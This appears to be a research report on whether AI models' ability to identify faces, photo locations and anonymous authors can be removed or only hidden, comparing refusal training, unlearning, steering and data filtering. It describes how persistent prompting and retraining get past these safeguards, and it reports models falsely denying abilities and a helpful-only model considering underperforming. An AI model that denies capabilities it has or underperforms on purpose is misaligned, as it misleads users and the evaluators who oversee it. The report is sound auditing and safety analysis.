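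For faces, a developer could get around this problem by listing public figures and removing the links between all other faces and names. The model would not recognise a stranger, so there would be no decision to make about naming them, and the developer would not need a list of private people. With filtering, the developer would keep the names of listed people in captions and replace all other names with general words, as Hintersdorf and colleagues did for the people they left out.

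Someone still has to choose who goes on the list. Having a Wikipedia page is a convenient criterion, but it would include some victims of famous crimes and leave out many local councillors. People also enter and leave public life. Adding a new senator might take only a few captioned photos, while removing one who has retired would require unlearning, with all its difficulties. A model that can recognise only famous faces may also misidentify a stranger as a celebrity who looks similar, so developers would have to train it to answer "I don't know".

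A list of public figures would fail for authorship, because public figures also write things in confidence. For example, reviewers for *Nature* and its sister journals are often prominent, and Fable 5.2 named them especially often. About 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers were for writers whose familiarity it had rated at 1.5 or higher on average, though these writers wrote only 45% of the texts. If the developer exempted everyone very familiar to the model, it would leave most of the ability it wanted to remove.

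A person can also be familiar to a model without being a public figure. Of the 208 Reddit comments that Opus 5.5 attributed correctly, 173 came from accounts with a familiarity of at least 1.5, and most people would not call a frequent poster in a programming forum a public figure. Conventional measures of prominence are poor predictors of whom a model can identify. Among the ICML reviewers, Fable 5.2's success rate had a correlation of only 0.13 with a reviewer's number of papers and 0.11 with their citations.

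For authorship, it would be better to distinguish between recalling who wrote a well-known text and inferring who wrote an unfamiliar one. A model can name the author of a famous opening sentence from memory, but to name the author of a new review it has to use what it has learned about the person. A developer could try to remove only the second ability, so that the model could still attribute quotations from published books. Historians would then lose help in identifying who wrote unsigned pamphlets, and nobody has tested whether the two abilities can be separated.

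Photos of places are easier in one respect. A model can often tell that a photo shows a private home without knowing which city the home is in, so it can decide how much to reveal without first identifying the place.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to settle the argument would be to remove a model's identification ability itself and measure the effect on the most similar useful abilities. No one appears to have published such an experiment for authorship or everyday photos. General tests are not enough, because a model could keep its scores in science and reading while losing its sense of a columnist's style. The medical experiments used biology as a closely related subject, and tests of identification need to measure abilities that are just as closely related.

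For authorship, researchers would need an open-weight model that can name a fair share of authors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash names about 5%, which is too few to test whether the ability can be removed. They could train the model to forget the links between texts and names for several hundred writers who had agreed to take part, then test it on other writers it could name before the training. The neighbouring tasks could include finding experts on a topic, attributing quotations from published books, matching a named author's voice and recognising AI writing.

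For everyday photos, the neighbouring tasks would be reading signs in many languages, naming plants, describing architecture and recognising landmarks. For faces, they would be describing expressions and clothes, recognising the public figures on the developer's list, using a name given in a caption and answering questions about named people.

Researchers should compare methods at the same level of forgetting, since any method looks harmless if it removes very little. They should also include a version of the model with refusal training, because that can make a model refuse related tasks too. If a treated model named 5% of the new writers instead of 40% and did almost as well as before at finding experts and matching voices, that would be strong evidence that the ability to identify authors can be separated from the abilities users need. If those abilities declined along with identification,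 supporters of refusals would be right about authorship, whatever the results for faces.

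## Which protection holds against which adversary

Even if a developer could remove a model's ability to identify people, places and authors without harming anything else, the removal would protect people only from those who couldn't undo or bypass it. A single refusal may stop someone who asks out of curiosity, but someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model for as long as they like.

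### Four adversaries

A casual user asks a chat app once, in plain words, and gives up if it doesn't help. An author trying to find out who wrote a hostile review is often this kind of user.

A persistent user has the same access but keeps trying. They reword the question, press for more detail, paste in more of the person's writing or switch from the app to the API.

A fine-tuning customer pays a developer to train a private version of a model on examples the customer uploads. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can inspect the uploads and keep its classifiers running on the finished model.

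Someone who has a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's software and retrain it on any data. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same.

The table compares how well the four methods hold against each adversary. "Identification" marks results from tests on real people, places or authors. "Stand-in" marks results from tests on other subjects, such as medicine, or on invented people. "Inferred" marks judgments made without direct measurement.

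| Method | Casual user | Persistent user | Fine-tuning customer | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Strong for photos of people, nearly absent for authors (identification) | Weak: a longer prompt brought back most withheld usernames (identification) | Weak unless the developer screens the uploads (inferred) | Very weak, because the ability is still in the weights (inferred) |
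| Unlearning | Strong for photos at its best, untested for authors (identification) | Doubtful: models could often still name a person from a clue (stand-in) | Weak unless the developer screens the uploads (inferred) | Weak without costly distillation afterwards (stand-in) |
| Representation-level intervention | Modest for locations (identification) | Unreliable: repeated requests defeated it on one model (identification) | Weak if trained into the weights (stand-in) | Weak if trained into the weights, useless if it is separate software (stand-in) |
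| Data filtering | Strong for faces in small models (identification) | Strong unless the user supplies the missing information (stand-in) | Fairly strong against training on other subjects (stand-in) | Strongest of the four, but still breakable (stand-in) |

The evidence is weaker for stronger adversaries. All four results for casual users come from tests of identification, but none of the results for customers or for people who have the model's weights do.

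### From one question to many

Refusal training works against casual users about as well as developers want it to. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse nearly all requests to identify people in photos, but the models Desai and colleagues tested rarely refused to name authors.

Unlearning can also defeat a casual user, but it may leave them with a wrong answer. The strong result in the table is for RMU in the tests by Chew and colleagues, and it is an average over faces, landmarks, cars and fruit. After Ko and colleagues applied targeted unlearning, a model was right about invented people only about a third of the time, but 98% of its answers were still the right kind, such as a place when the question was where someone lived. A casual user can't tell which answers are true and might go looking for the wrong person.

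A persistent user can easily paste in all the posts they have found under one pseudonym, and longer texts are easier to attribute. In Desai and colleagues' data, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. Each group contained only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have come from better-known writers.

Chen and colleagues compared how well steering and fine-tuning limit the detail a model gives when a user keeps asking where a photo was taken. The fine-tuning used answers that gave the right amount of detail, which is close to refusal training. In the first test, they sent one plain request per photo. In the second, they asked the model to reason about the location and then pressed for more detail, with up to four requests per photo. The table shows the percentage of answers in each test that were more precise than human labellers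 thought appropriate.

| Model | No protection | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.0 → 30.9 | 19.3 → 32.9 | 16.9 → 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 43.6 → 53.5 | 13.2 → 35.8 | 30.7 → 39.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 40.7 → 36.6 | 12.3 → 23.0 | 28.0 → 32.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2 → 16.2 | 28.0 → 14.0 | 18.8 → 14.2 |

On three of the four models, repeated requests weakened both protections. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, steering ended up much worse than no protection, probably because the software sorts photos by an activation that reflects the question as well as the picture. A more insistent question can make the software classify a private photo as public and push the model towards a precise answer.

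The researchers' follow-up supports this explanation. They refitted only the sorting step, using both plain and insistent requests, and the 56.4% fell to 33.3%. The figure also fell on Qwen3.5-4B, from 39.9% to 20.7%, although overly vague answers became much more common, but on InstructBLIP it rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. The refitting also used the wording of the test requests, which a developer could not count on knowing in advance.

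Filtering training data leaves a persistent user with little to extract, but the user can supply the missing information, as O'Brien and colleagues found with biology abstracts. Users can also supply information about people. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) invented 40 people, gave models photos and records of them, and tested whether the models could link the pieces that belonged to the same person. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 0.87 out of 1 across these tasks. Because the people were invented, filtering names from the model's training data would have made no difference.

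### Retraining through a service or at home

Developers who offer fine-tuning can control what customers teach a model. When OpenAI opened image fine-tuning to customers in 2024, it wrote in its documentation that it would exclude pictures of people and faces from the uploaded data. That blocks the most direct way to restore face recognition. A similar rule for authorship would be hard to apply, because ordinary business documents are full of authors' names.

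Customers can also remove a safeguard by accident. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, this happened to circuit breakers but not to filtering, which is why filtering rates higher against customers in the table.

Screening and monitoring stop working once someone else holds the weights. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that people can often recover abilities that unlearning seems to have removed. Methods applied during pretraining have usually done better in relearning tests, but no method has withstood an attacker with enough suitable data.

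### What a twentyfold increase costs

Glarou and Jaggi report one of the largest improvements. After filtering and suppression, their model with 1.03 billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to relearn medicine, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone.

Training on one token takes roughly six operations per weight, two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. The total is therefore about

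6 × (1.03 × 10⁹ weights) × (2.09 × 10⁶ tokens) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A modern AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, the relearning takes about 32 seconds. After filtering alone, it takes a twentieth of that, or about a second and a half.

The ratio is large because the starting figure was tiny. An attacker cares about the total, and half a minute on a rented chip costs a few cents. The attacker may have to try several learning rates, since Glarou and Jaggi counted only the one that worked fastest, but ten attempts would still take only about five minutes. Pretraining the same model took about 21 billion tokens, or nearly four days' work for one chip, and relearning took 0.01% of that.

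The ratio and the half-minute don't apply directly to a frontier model. The advantage over filtering grew with size in these experiments, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 4, 14 and 20 times in the larger ones, but four small models are too few to tell whether the trend continues. The computing time depends even more on what one assumes. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, relearning on one chip would take about 52 minutes if it still required 2.09 million tokens, or about 35 days if it required the same 0.01% of the pretraining tokens. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 1,000, and the experiments give little reason to prefer either.

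The target in these tests was also modest. The attacker only had to make the model match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting medical papers, and a model with a billion weights contains little medical knowledge. Restoring a frontier model's full knowledge would probably take more effort.

Training a model on a few medical papers helps it with others, but it has to learn each stranger's name separately. Someone who wants a model to recognise everyone therefore has to collect everyone's names and photos, which costs far more than the computing time. Face-search companies have already collected much of this data.

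### Knowledge from outside the model

A developer can change only its own model. Lermen and colleagues showed that agents that search the web for clues need no stored link between a writer and a name. Other tools can also identify authors. Zhang and Zhang attributed news articles by combining measurements of writing style with a language model's reasoning, and their system was highly accurate, particularly when they added a database. An employer that keeps signed emails already has part of such a database.

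Someone determined to identify a person will often do better with a specialised service than with a chat model. PimEyes lets members of the public upload a photo of a face and see web pages with similar faces. Clearview AI sells face search to police forces and has collected tens of billions of photos. GeoSpy, made by Graylark, estimates where a photo was taken. Removing every face from OpenAI's models would make little difference to a PimEyes subscriber.

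Open-weight models will also get better. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model in the authorship test, is far behind the closed models. But in Desai and colleagues' separate test of whether a person or an AI supplied a text's prose and ideas, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro got both right for 63% of documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a closed model from 2025, scored 59%, and today's best closed models reach about 91%. Accuracy on this test is closely correlated with a model's general capability. If the same is true of naming authors, open-weight models could soon do what only closed ones can do now. They might lag further on this task, though, because it depends on remembering many individual people.

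By 2025, some open-weight models had overtaken some closed ones on images. In *MultiPriv*'s tests of how well models recognise and extract private details in pictures, the open-weight QVQ-72B-Preview scored 0.45, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.40 and GPT-4o at 0.34, but behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.58. The test counted refusals as failures, so the closed models may have been more capable than their scores suggest. Someone choosing a tool, however, gets no more from a model that refuses than from one that is unable to answer.

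A closed-model developer's safeguards protect people only from users who don't switch to another model. Switching doesn't require expensive hardware, because hosting companies run open-weight models for anyone who pays.

### Law, platform rules and limits on access

Privacy International argues for protections beyond the model itself. Its report on photo location covers discriminatory policing, profiling and gendered threats. The organisation warns that people may express themselves or gather less freely if any picture can reveal where they were, and that social media companies could make money from locations they infer from users' photos. A refusal by ChatGPT offers no protection against a police force or social media company that runs its own model. Privacy International points to gaps in accountability and calls for "harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation, and governance".

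Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers much of this. It applies to any information that relates to an identifiable person, including location, and gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone. A company that infers users' home addresses from their photos therefore needs a legal basis, even if the photos are public.

The law also bears on the choice between removal and refusal. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, taking into account all the means people are reasonably likely to use. A model that still holds a private person's name and reveals it after a reworded question would struggle to meet that standard, and would have a much weaker claim to anonymity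 than a model that never learned the name.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned companies from building or expanding face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photos from the internet or CCTV. Police may use live face recognition in public spaces only for certain purposes, such as finding missing people. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, such as documenting their models and, for the most capable models, assessing serious risks. None of those duties specifically concerns identifying authors or working out where photos were taken.

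The United States has no general federal privacy law. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans, and lets individuals sue. California's privacy act covers any information that someone could reasonably link to a person, but exempts much of what is already public.

The GDPR and the AI Act do little to stop private snooping because both largely exempt people acting for purely personal reasons. A man who uploads a photo to find his ex-wife may be breaking a stalking law, but the police can act only if someone discovers what he did.

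Enforcement against companies is also uneven. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, and Clearview replied that it had no business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. Governments can write exceptions for themselves. Amnesty International (2026) expresses grave concern about legal changes in Hungary that allow facial recognition against Pride marches, and criticises a migration exemption in the AI Act. Marchers in Budapest can't rely on the state to restrict facial recognition when the state wants to use it against them.

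Limits on access can work faster than legislation. In January 2025, 404 Media reported that members of the public had tried to use GeoSpy to find particular women. After the outlet contacted Graylark, the company closed public access to the tool. This immediately cut off both casual and persistent users, but police customers kept their access.

Services could also keep records of who looks for whom. *Where on Earth?* recommends keeping audit trails for systems that look up locations online and training models to decline requests for a precise place. Records don't prevent the first misuse, but investigators can use them to trace it afterwards.

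Websites can limit bulk copying of posts and photos, which would hinder both search agents and anyone building a database. But as Desai and colleagues point out, deleting old posts does not remove them from the weights of existing models.

### How much friction helps

If developers change only one model, a determined person will find another way to identify a stranger. Supporters of safeguards argue that the change still prevents many identifications, because most people who might look up a stranger aren't determined.

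In March 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote a short blog post, *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization*, about the work of Lermen and colleagues. In a comment on the post, a reader called Jane suggested that little had changed for people with powerful enemies, who already had to guard every detail. She thought the people now at risk were those whom nobody would have paid an investigator to track down. If she is right, most anonymous writers were never hard to find, but were safe because finding them was more trouble than it was worth.

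Using an AI model to name a text's author now costs very little. Desai and colleagues paid about $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol judge whether a person or an AI had written them, with almost the same prompt they used for naming authors. At under three cents per text, price will deter nobody, and the model's refusal may be the only obstacle left for an ordinary user.

Suppose 1,000 people wonder who is behind an anonymous account. Of these, 900 ask a chatbot once, 90 keep pressing it, and ten turn to other tools. Reliably refusing a plain question would stop the 900 who ask once, and a filter that kept the name out of the model might also stop the 90 who keep pressing. These numbers are made up, and no one seems to have measured the real ones, but casual users probably outnumber the rest by a wide margin.

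However, the number of snoops is a poor measure of harm, because the ten who go elsewhere may include the abusive ex-partner, who has time and a strong motive and already knows which town or workplace to look for. Refusal adds friction, which is a good reason for a developer to make it the default, but it doesn't make it safe for a woman in hiding to post her photos.

A refusal also protects more when the alternatives are worse. If a model refuses to name a face, the user can turn to PimEyes, which is easy to find and use. No comparably popular service seems to name the author of a single unsigned text, so the leading chat models are probably the easiest way to do it. Developers currently restrict author identification less than other kinds. Refusing it by default would make the most difference, at least until an open-weight model can also name authors.

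## Can outsiders tell removal from concealment?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, within two months of Opus 4.7, the model that had named Kelsey Piper from an unpublished column. Users who repeated their authorship experiments found that the new model refused to guess much more often, and its guesses seemed less accurate. One blogger with a small readership, whom Opus 4.7 had often identified, reported that Opus 4.8 never did. Another writer spent four turns persuading Opus 4.8 to guess, and the right name was not among the first twenty it offered. Opus 4.7 had answered the same prompt correctly without persuasion.

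Users had no way to find out whether Anthropic had removed the model's ability to identify anonymous writers or the model had only stopped displaying it. Removal would have made those writers safer, but if the ability remained, a better prompt could still expose them.

The reports are informal and conflicting. The writer who needed four turns had earlier got a correct answer from Opus 4.8 using 500 words of an unpublished post with the most obvious clues removed. Opus 4.7 was inconsistent too. Järviniemi reports in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* that one prompt containing two of his messages produced his name about half the time. At that rate, a single failure by the newer model is very weak evidence of a change. Five failures in a row would happen by chance only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), but most users didn't report how many times they tried.

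Nobody appears to have compared the two models on a large set of texts, and Desai and colleagues did not include Opus 4.8 in their authorship test. Whatever happened didn't last, since Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later in the year, name authors well.

### Four explanations for the change

Users suggested that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse, trained it not to make unfounded guesses, or changed the training data, or that Opus 4.8 was simply a worse model. These explanations lead to different predictions.

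| Explanation | When a user asks plainly | When a user gets the model to answer | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | More refusals, even for famous writers | About as accurate as Opus 4.7 | Little change |
| Training against unfounded guesses | More "I don't know", mostly for lesser-known writers | About as accurate as Opus 4.7 | More "I don't know" on hard factual questions |
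| Changed training data | More wrong names | Less accurate | Possibly less knowledge of the writers themselves |
| General regression | More wrong names | Less accurate | Worse at most things |

The extra refusals favour the first two explanations and the poor guesses favour the last two, so none of them fits all the reports.

General regression is the weakest explanation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all the company's capability tests. The user who proposed this explanation cited a lower score on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated business, but that is only one of dozens of tests.

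The case for changed data is harder to assess. Anthropic might have stripped bylines from web pages to clean up its data, or used more AI-written text, which would reduce the share written by human authors. The company discloses that it trained Opus 4.8 partly on text generated by other models and that its filtering methods include "deduplication and classification", which may or may not include removing bylines. The strong performance of Opus 5.5 a few months later counts somewhat against this explanation, since Anthropic would have had to restore the missing data or make up for it in some other way.

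Training against unfounded guesses has the most support. Anthropic states that it trains Claude to decline to answer when unsure and to avoid claiming capabilities it lacks. On four tests of factual recall without web access, Opus 4.8 gave the fewest wrong answers of six Claude models, mainly because it abstained more often. Its number of right answers minus wrong ones was about the same as Opus 4.7's. *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's launch announcement, also lists honesty among the most prominent improvements.

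An author's name is the sort of uncertain fact that this training would affect, and Claude models tend to underestimate how often they identify authors correctly. On the public texts in the study by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. A model that underestimates its accuracy and declines when unsure will withhold many names that it would have got right. This doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 guessed badly after users had persuaded it to answer. One speculative explanation is that a model spends little reasoning on a task it has just called impossible.

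Anthropic does not appear to have explained the change. Its system card is nearly 250 pages long and lists no test of author identification, so the company may not have noticed the change before release. It has since had a reason to investigate, because Desai and colleagues told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing them.

### Asking harder

A tester with only chat access can try many different prompts. If the model correctly names who wrote an unpublished text, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, but failures are much weaker evidence that the ability is gone. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts). That figure applies only to prompts and texts like those tested, and a different wording might work. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning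 Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that models treated with the unlearning method RMU resisted many automated attacks but failed against attacks that people wrote by hand.

A correct identification can also mislead, because the model may have used clues from outside the text. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while correctly naming them as a text's author. A long persuasive prompt can reveal the user's profession or interests, which makes a correct guess more likely if the user wrote the text and less likely if someone else did. Testers should therefore use other people's writing and the same prompt for every text.

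Outsiders should also start with writers whom earlier models knew well. In five repeated runs by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 named the author correctly every time for 93% of comments from the users it rated most familiar, and for 0.4% of comments from users it rated unfamiliar. A drop from 93% would show up within a few dozen texts. Most people who tested Opus 4.8 used their own writing, but a change is harder to detect with a minor blogger whom the older model named only half the time.

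Evaluators learn more if the developer gives them a version of the model without refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of one model that it released in June, describes giving outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. If a version without this training also fails to name anyone, refusal training is less likely to be the cause of the failure.

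Even testing a model without its safeguards leaves some doubt about what it can do. For its tests on biological weapons, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version, from which it had removed the safeguards against harmful requests. On a small fraction of the tasks, this version still considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly change its conclusions. An outside evaluator without access to the model's reasoning would have seen only a poor answer.

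### Retraining on some facts and testing others

An ordinary relearning test can't tell whether a model has recovered hidden knowledge or learned it afresh, a flaw that Deeb and Roger wanted to fix. They begin with a strict definition of removal:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the original weights, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. If a developer had completely removed the date, U(θ) would not differ in any predictable way between that case and the real one.

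No one can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They take facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make the model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four-fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining can't teach the model the remaining facts, so any that reappear must still have been in the weights. In their experiments, an attacker had 628 facts to train on and 157 to recover. The score is the recovery rate:

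accuracy of the treated model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after retraining.

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when unlearning left other knowledge largely intact. More aggressive unlearning did not solve the problem. Most of the dates targeted for removal were still recoverable with an RMU setting so strong that accuracy on knowledge the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

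Removal looked more successful with planted facts. After the researchers had taught the model random birthdays by fine-tuning, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%. That is close to complete removal, because a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing among four options, which would be a recovery rate of 28% if the original model had scored 90%. To check that the birthdays were independent, the researchers gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen them, and it reached 31.2% at best.

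Deeb and Roger also built a model they knew was concealing knowledge. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then trained it to forget some of the birthdays and keep the others by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had learned was still there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but after retraining on some of them, the model scored 83% on the rest. The test also recovered knowledge from a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, although this took a longer search for the right training settings.

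A high recovery rate is good evidence of concealment, but a low one does not prove removal. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. A low rate is still stronger evidence of removal than a series of failed prompts.

All of these facts are stand-ins for identification. The test should suit faces well, because a model has to learn each person's face separately.

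The test is less straightforward for identifying authors. Deeb and Roger warn that it does not work for skills such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. A model retrained to name 400 writers might learn to identify some others by combining what it already knows about their jobs and opinions, even if it had no hidden link between their names and their prose. Locating everyday photos depends even more on general skill, so recovering that ability would be weak evidence of what the developer had left behind.

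The test requires access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. An outsider could not run it on faces through a service that excludes pictures of faces from customers' uploads, as OpenAI's did under its 2024 rules. The developer could run it instead, with the auditor choosing which people to hold back until the end.

### Probes, untouched models and familiarity

An auditor who has the weights can look for a name inside the model even if the model never produces it. This is most useful for checking methods that act while the model runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, cautions that such methods can suppress an answer and leave the underlying representation intact. If a probe can read the reviewer's identity from the activations when the model has just output "I don't know", the developer has at most blocked the answer.

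When a probe finds nothing, the auditor knows only that this kind of formula could not read the name from those layers on those inputs. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly even on RMU models whose knowledge people can still extract with the right prompt. RMU scrambles the activations that a probe reads, but the knowledge is still in the weights.

A probe can also suggest that a model connects an author's name with their writing when it doesn't. Suppose an auditor trains a probe on fifty of Anna's essays and fifty by other people. The probe might learn to recognise Anna's essays from general features of style, even if the model had never connected her name with her writing. To guard against this, the auditor could train the same kind of probe for writers who have never published anything, and count only how much more accurate Anna's probe is than theirs.

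The most convincing test compares the treated model with one that never saw the data. The developer would train this comparison model in the same way but without the names, and the auditor would check whether the treated model gives similar answers and takes as long to learn the names when retrained. Both checks matter, since the formerly bilingual model of Lee and colleagues would have passed the first but not the second. A treated model that passes both has probably lost what it learned from the names, though it might still identify people by inference, as the comparison model might.

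Few developers will pay for a second pretraining run just for an audit. A cheaper test would use only the treated model. The auditor would teach it to recognise some people it had supposedly forgotten and some who had never appeared online. If it needed ten photos of each stranger but only two of each forgotten person, the model had retained something about the forgotten people. This would also supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger find missing from ordinary relearning tests. The two groups would have to be similar in other ways, and a pass would still apply only to the people and training method tested.

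Familiarity ratings cost almost nothing to collect and need only chat access. They predict which writers a model can name, even when the ratings come from a different model, so an auditor can use an older model's ratings to estimate which writers a new model should be able to name. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of about 60% of texts by people they rated 3. If a new model named none of the same writers, the auditor would need to find out why.

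The new model's ratings narrow down the possible explanations. If it rates the writers 3 but never names their texts, the developer may have removed only the link between style and name, or trained the model to withhold it. If it rates them 0, the developer may have filtered the data, or trained the model to deny knowing people. Ratings can point to suspicious cases, but they can't show that a model isn't concealing knowledge, because training can change the ratings too.

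### What a developer can show an auditor

The four methods leave different kinds of evidence behind.

| Method | What the developer can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | The filter, its error rates, and records of what it removed and what the model trained on | Whether the model can infer what it was never taught |
| Unlearning | The weights before and after, and the forget set | Whether a stronger attack would bring the ability back |
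| Representation-level intervention | The same model with the block on and off, if the block is separate software | Whether users can get around the block |
| Refusal training | The share of test requests that the model refuses | What the model could do if it answered |

Filtering has an advantage that the relearning tests don't capture. Its records don't depend on how the model behaves, so training the model in what to say can't falsify them. An auditor could draw 10,000 random pages from the cleaned data and look for surviving bylines. If there were none, the true share of pages with bylines would very likely be below 0.03%.

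The auditor would also have to confirm that the company used this data and nothing else. Later training could put the names back, especially if it includes text from another model that was trained on them. AI companies guard their training data closely, so such an audit would need confidential access and probably legal pressure.

For unlearning, an auditor needs the weights of both the treated model and the original, because the recovery rate compares the two. The forget set may itself be sensitive if it lists private people and their photos. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to reach, and release the treated models so others can attack them. A company with a closed model could let an auditor attack the treated model on the company's premises.

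If developers can switch an intervention off, the model still has the ability, and the auditor's job is to measure how well the block works. The same is true of refusal training. OpenAI's figure of 98% for GPT-4V was a legitimate claim about behavior, although such a figure may hold for only one interface, as the gap between Claude Code and the API showed. The figure would be misleading if OpenAI presented it as evidence that the model could not recognise faces.

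### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic briefly had an official policy of concealment, applied through a safeguard on requests for help with developing advanced AI models. The safeguard did not cover identification, but the same techniques would work there too.

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original system card for Fable 5, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on AI development requests, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. For cybersecurity and biology, users saw a notice when a safeguard switched them to a weaker model. For AI development, Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The methods included modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors to the model's activations, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning,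 which adjusts a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic said it imposed the limits because recent models can speed up AI development, including at companies that might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It later explained why it had hidden the limits, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with few false positives.

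Critics objected within hours of the release, and they included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, summarises their view that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work but calls hiding the restrictions a serious mistake.

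Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests now go visibly to Opus 4.8, or the API returns a reason for the refusal. Anthropic also disclosed in the revised system card that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, although it says the launched version did not increase signs of distress.

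Outsiders learned of the hidden limits because Anthropic had disclosed them in a 319-page document. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on chip design that week without reading the document could easily have concluded that the model was bad at chip design. Similarly, if a steering vector made a model's guesses about authors less precise, an evaluator could easily conclude that the model was bad at identifying authors. Users would also have little reason to suspect anything, because such requests are so rare and the answers so plausible.

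Visible safeguards can still mislead evaluators. When a safeguard in Claude Code switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, the change appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had tested. Anthropic could measure the effect because Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, a safeguard sent 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. An auditor with access to both versions could attribute that gap to the safeguards, but one with only Fable 5 might mistake its lower score for a limit of the model.

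### "I can't" and "I won't"

Users who pressed Opus 4.8 to name an author said it insisted that it was unable to, and that it dismissed reports of earlier Claude models doing so as wishful thinking or attempts at manipulation. If the model did have the ability, its denial was false as well as unhelpful.

A model trained to be modest about itself could easily learn to deny an ability it has, even if its developer never asked it to hide that ability. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude not to claim capabilities it lacks, and most of what people had written about language models before 2026 would suggest that they can't recognise an ordinary blogger's prose. In other cases the developer asks for the pretence. In 2024 Anthropic instructed Claude to respond as if it were completely face blind, whatever it could recognise.

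The difference matters to the people the safeguard is meant to protect. Suppose a whistleblower pastes a draft into a chatbot to find out whether her style gives her away. If it answers "I won't guess who wrote this", she has learned nothing and will probably stay careful. If it answers "I can't tell who wrote this", she may publish the draft, and her employer may then get her name from the chatbot with a longer prompt. A false denial also misleads researchers who track what models can do and makes honest answers of "I don't know" less credible.

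Evaluators can look for false denials. One user noticed that Claude's reasoning sometimes came close to the right person before Claude said in its final answer that it had no idea. Claude may have been concealing what it knew, or it may have had a good hunch but too little confidence to state it. The clues in the reasoning could help distinguish the two. When Desai and colleagues analysed Fable 5.2's explanations for 5,000 conference reviews, remarks about layout and structure were associated with wrong answers, and references to earlier research with right ones. Denials that follow several specific clues are therefore worth examining more closely.

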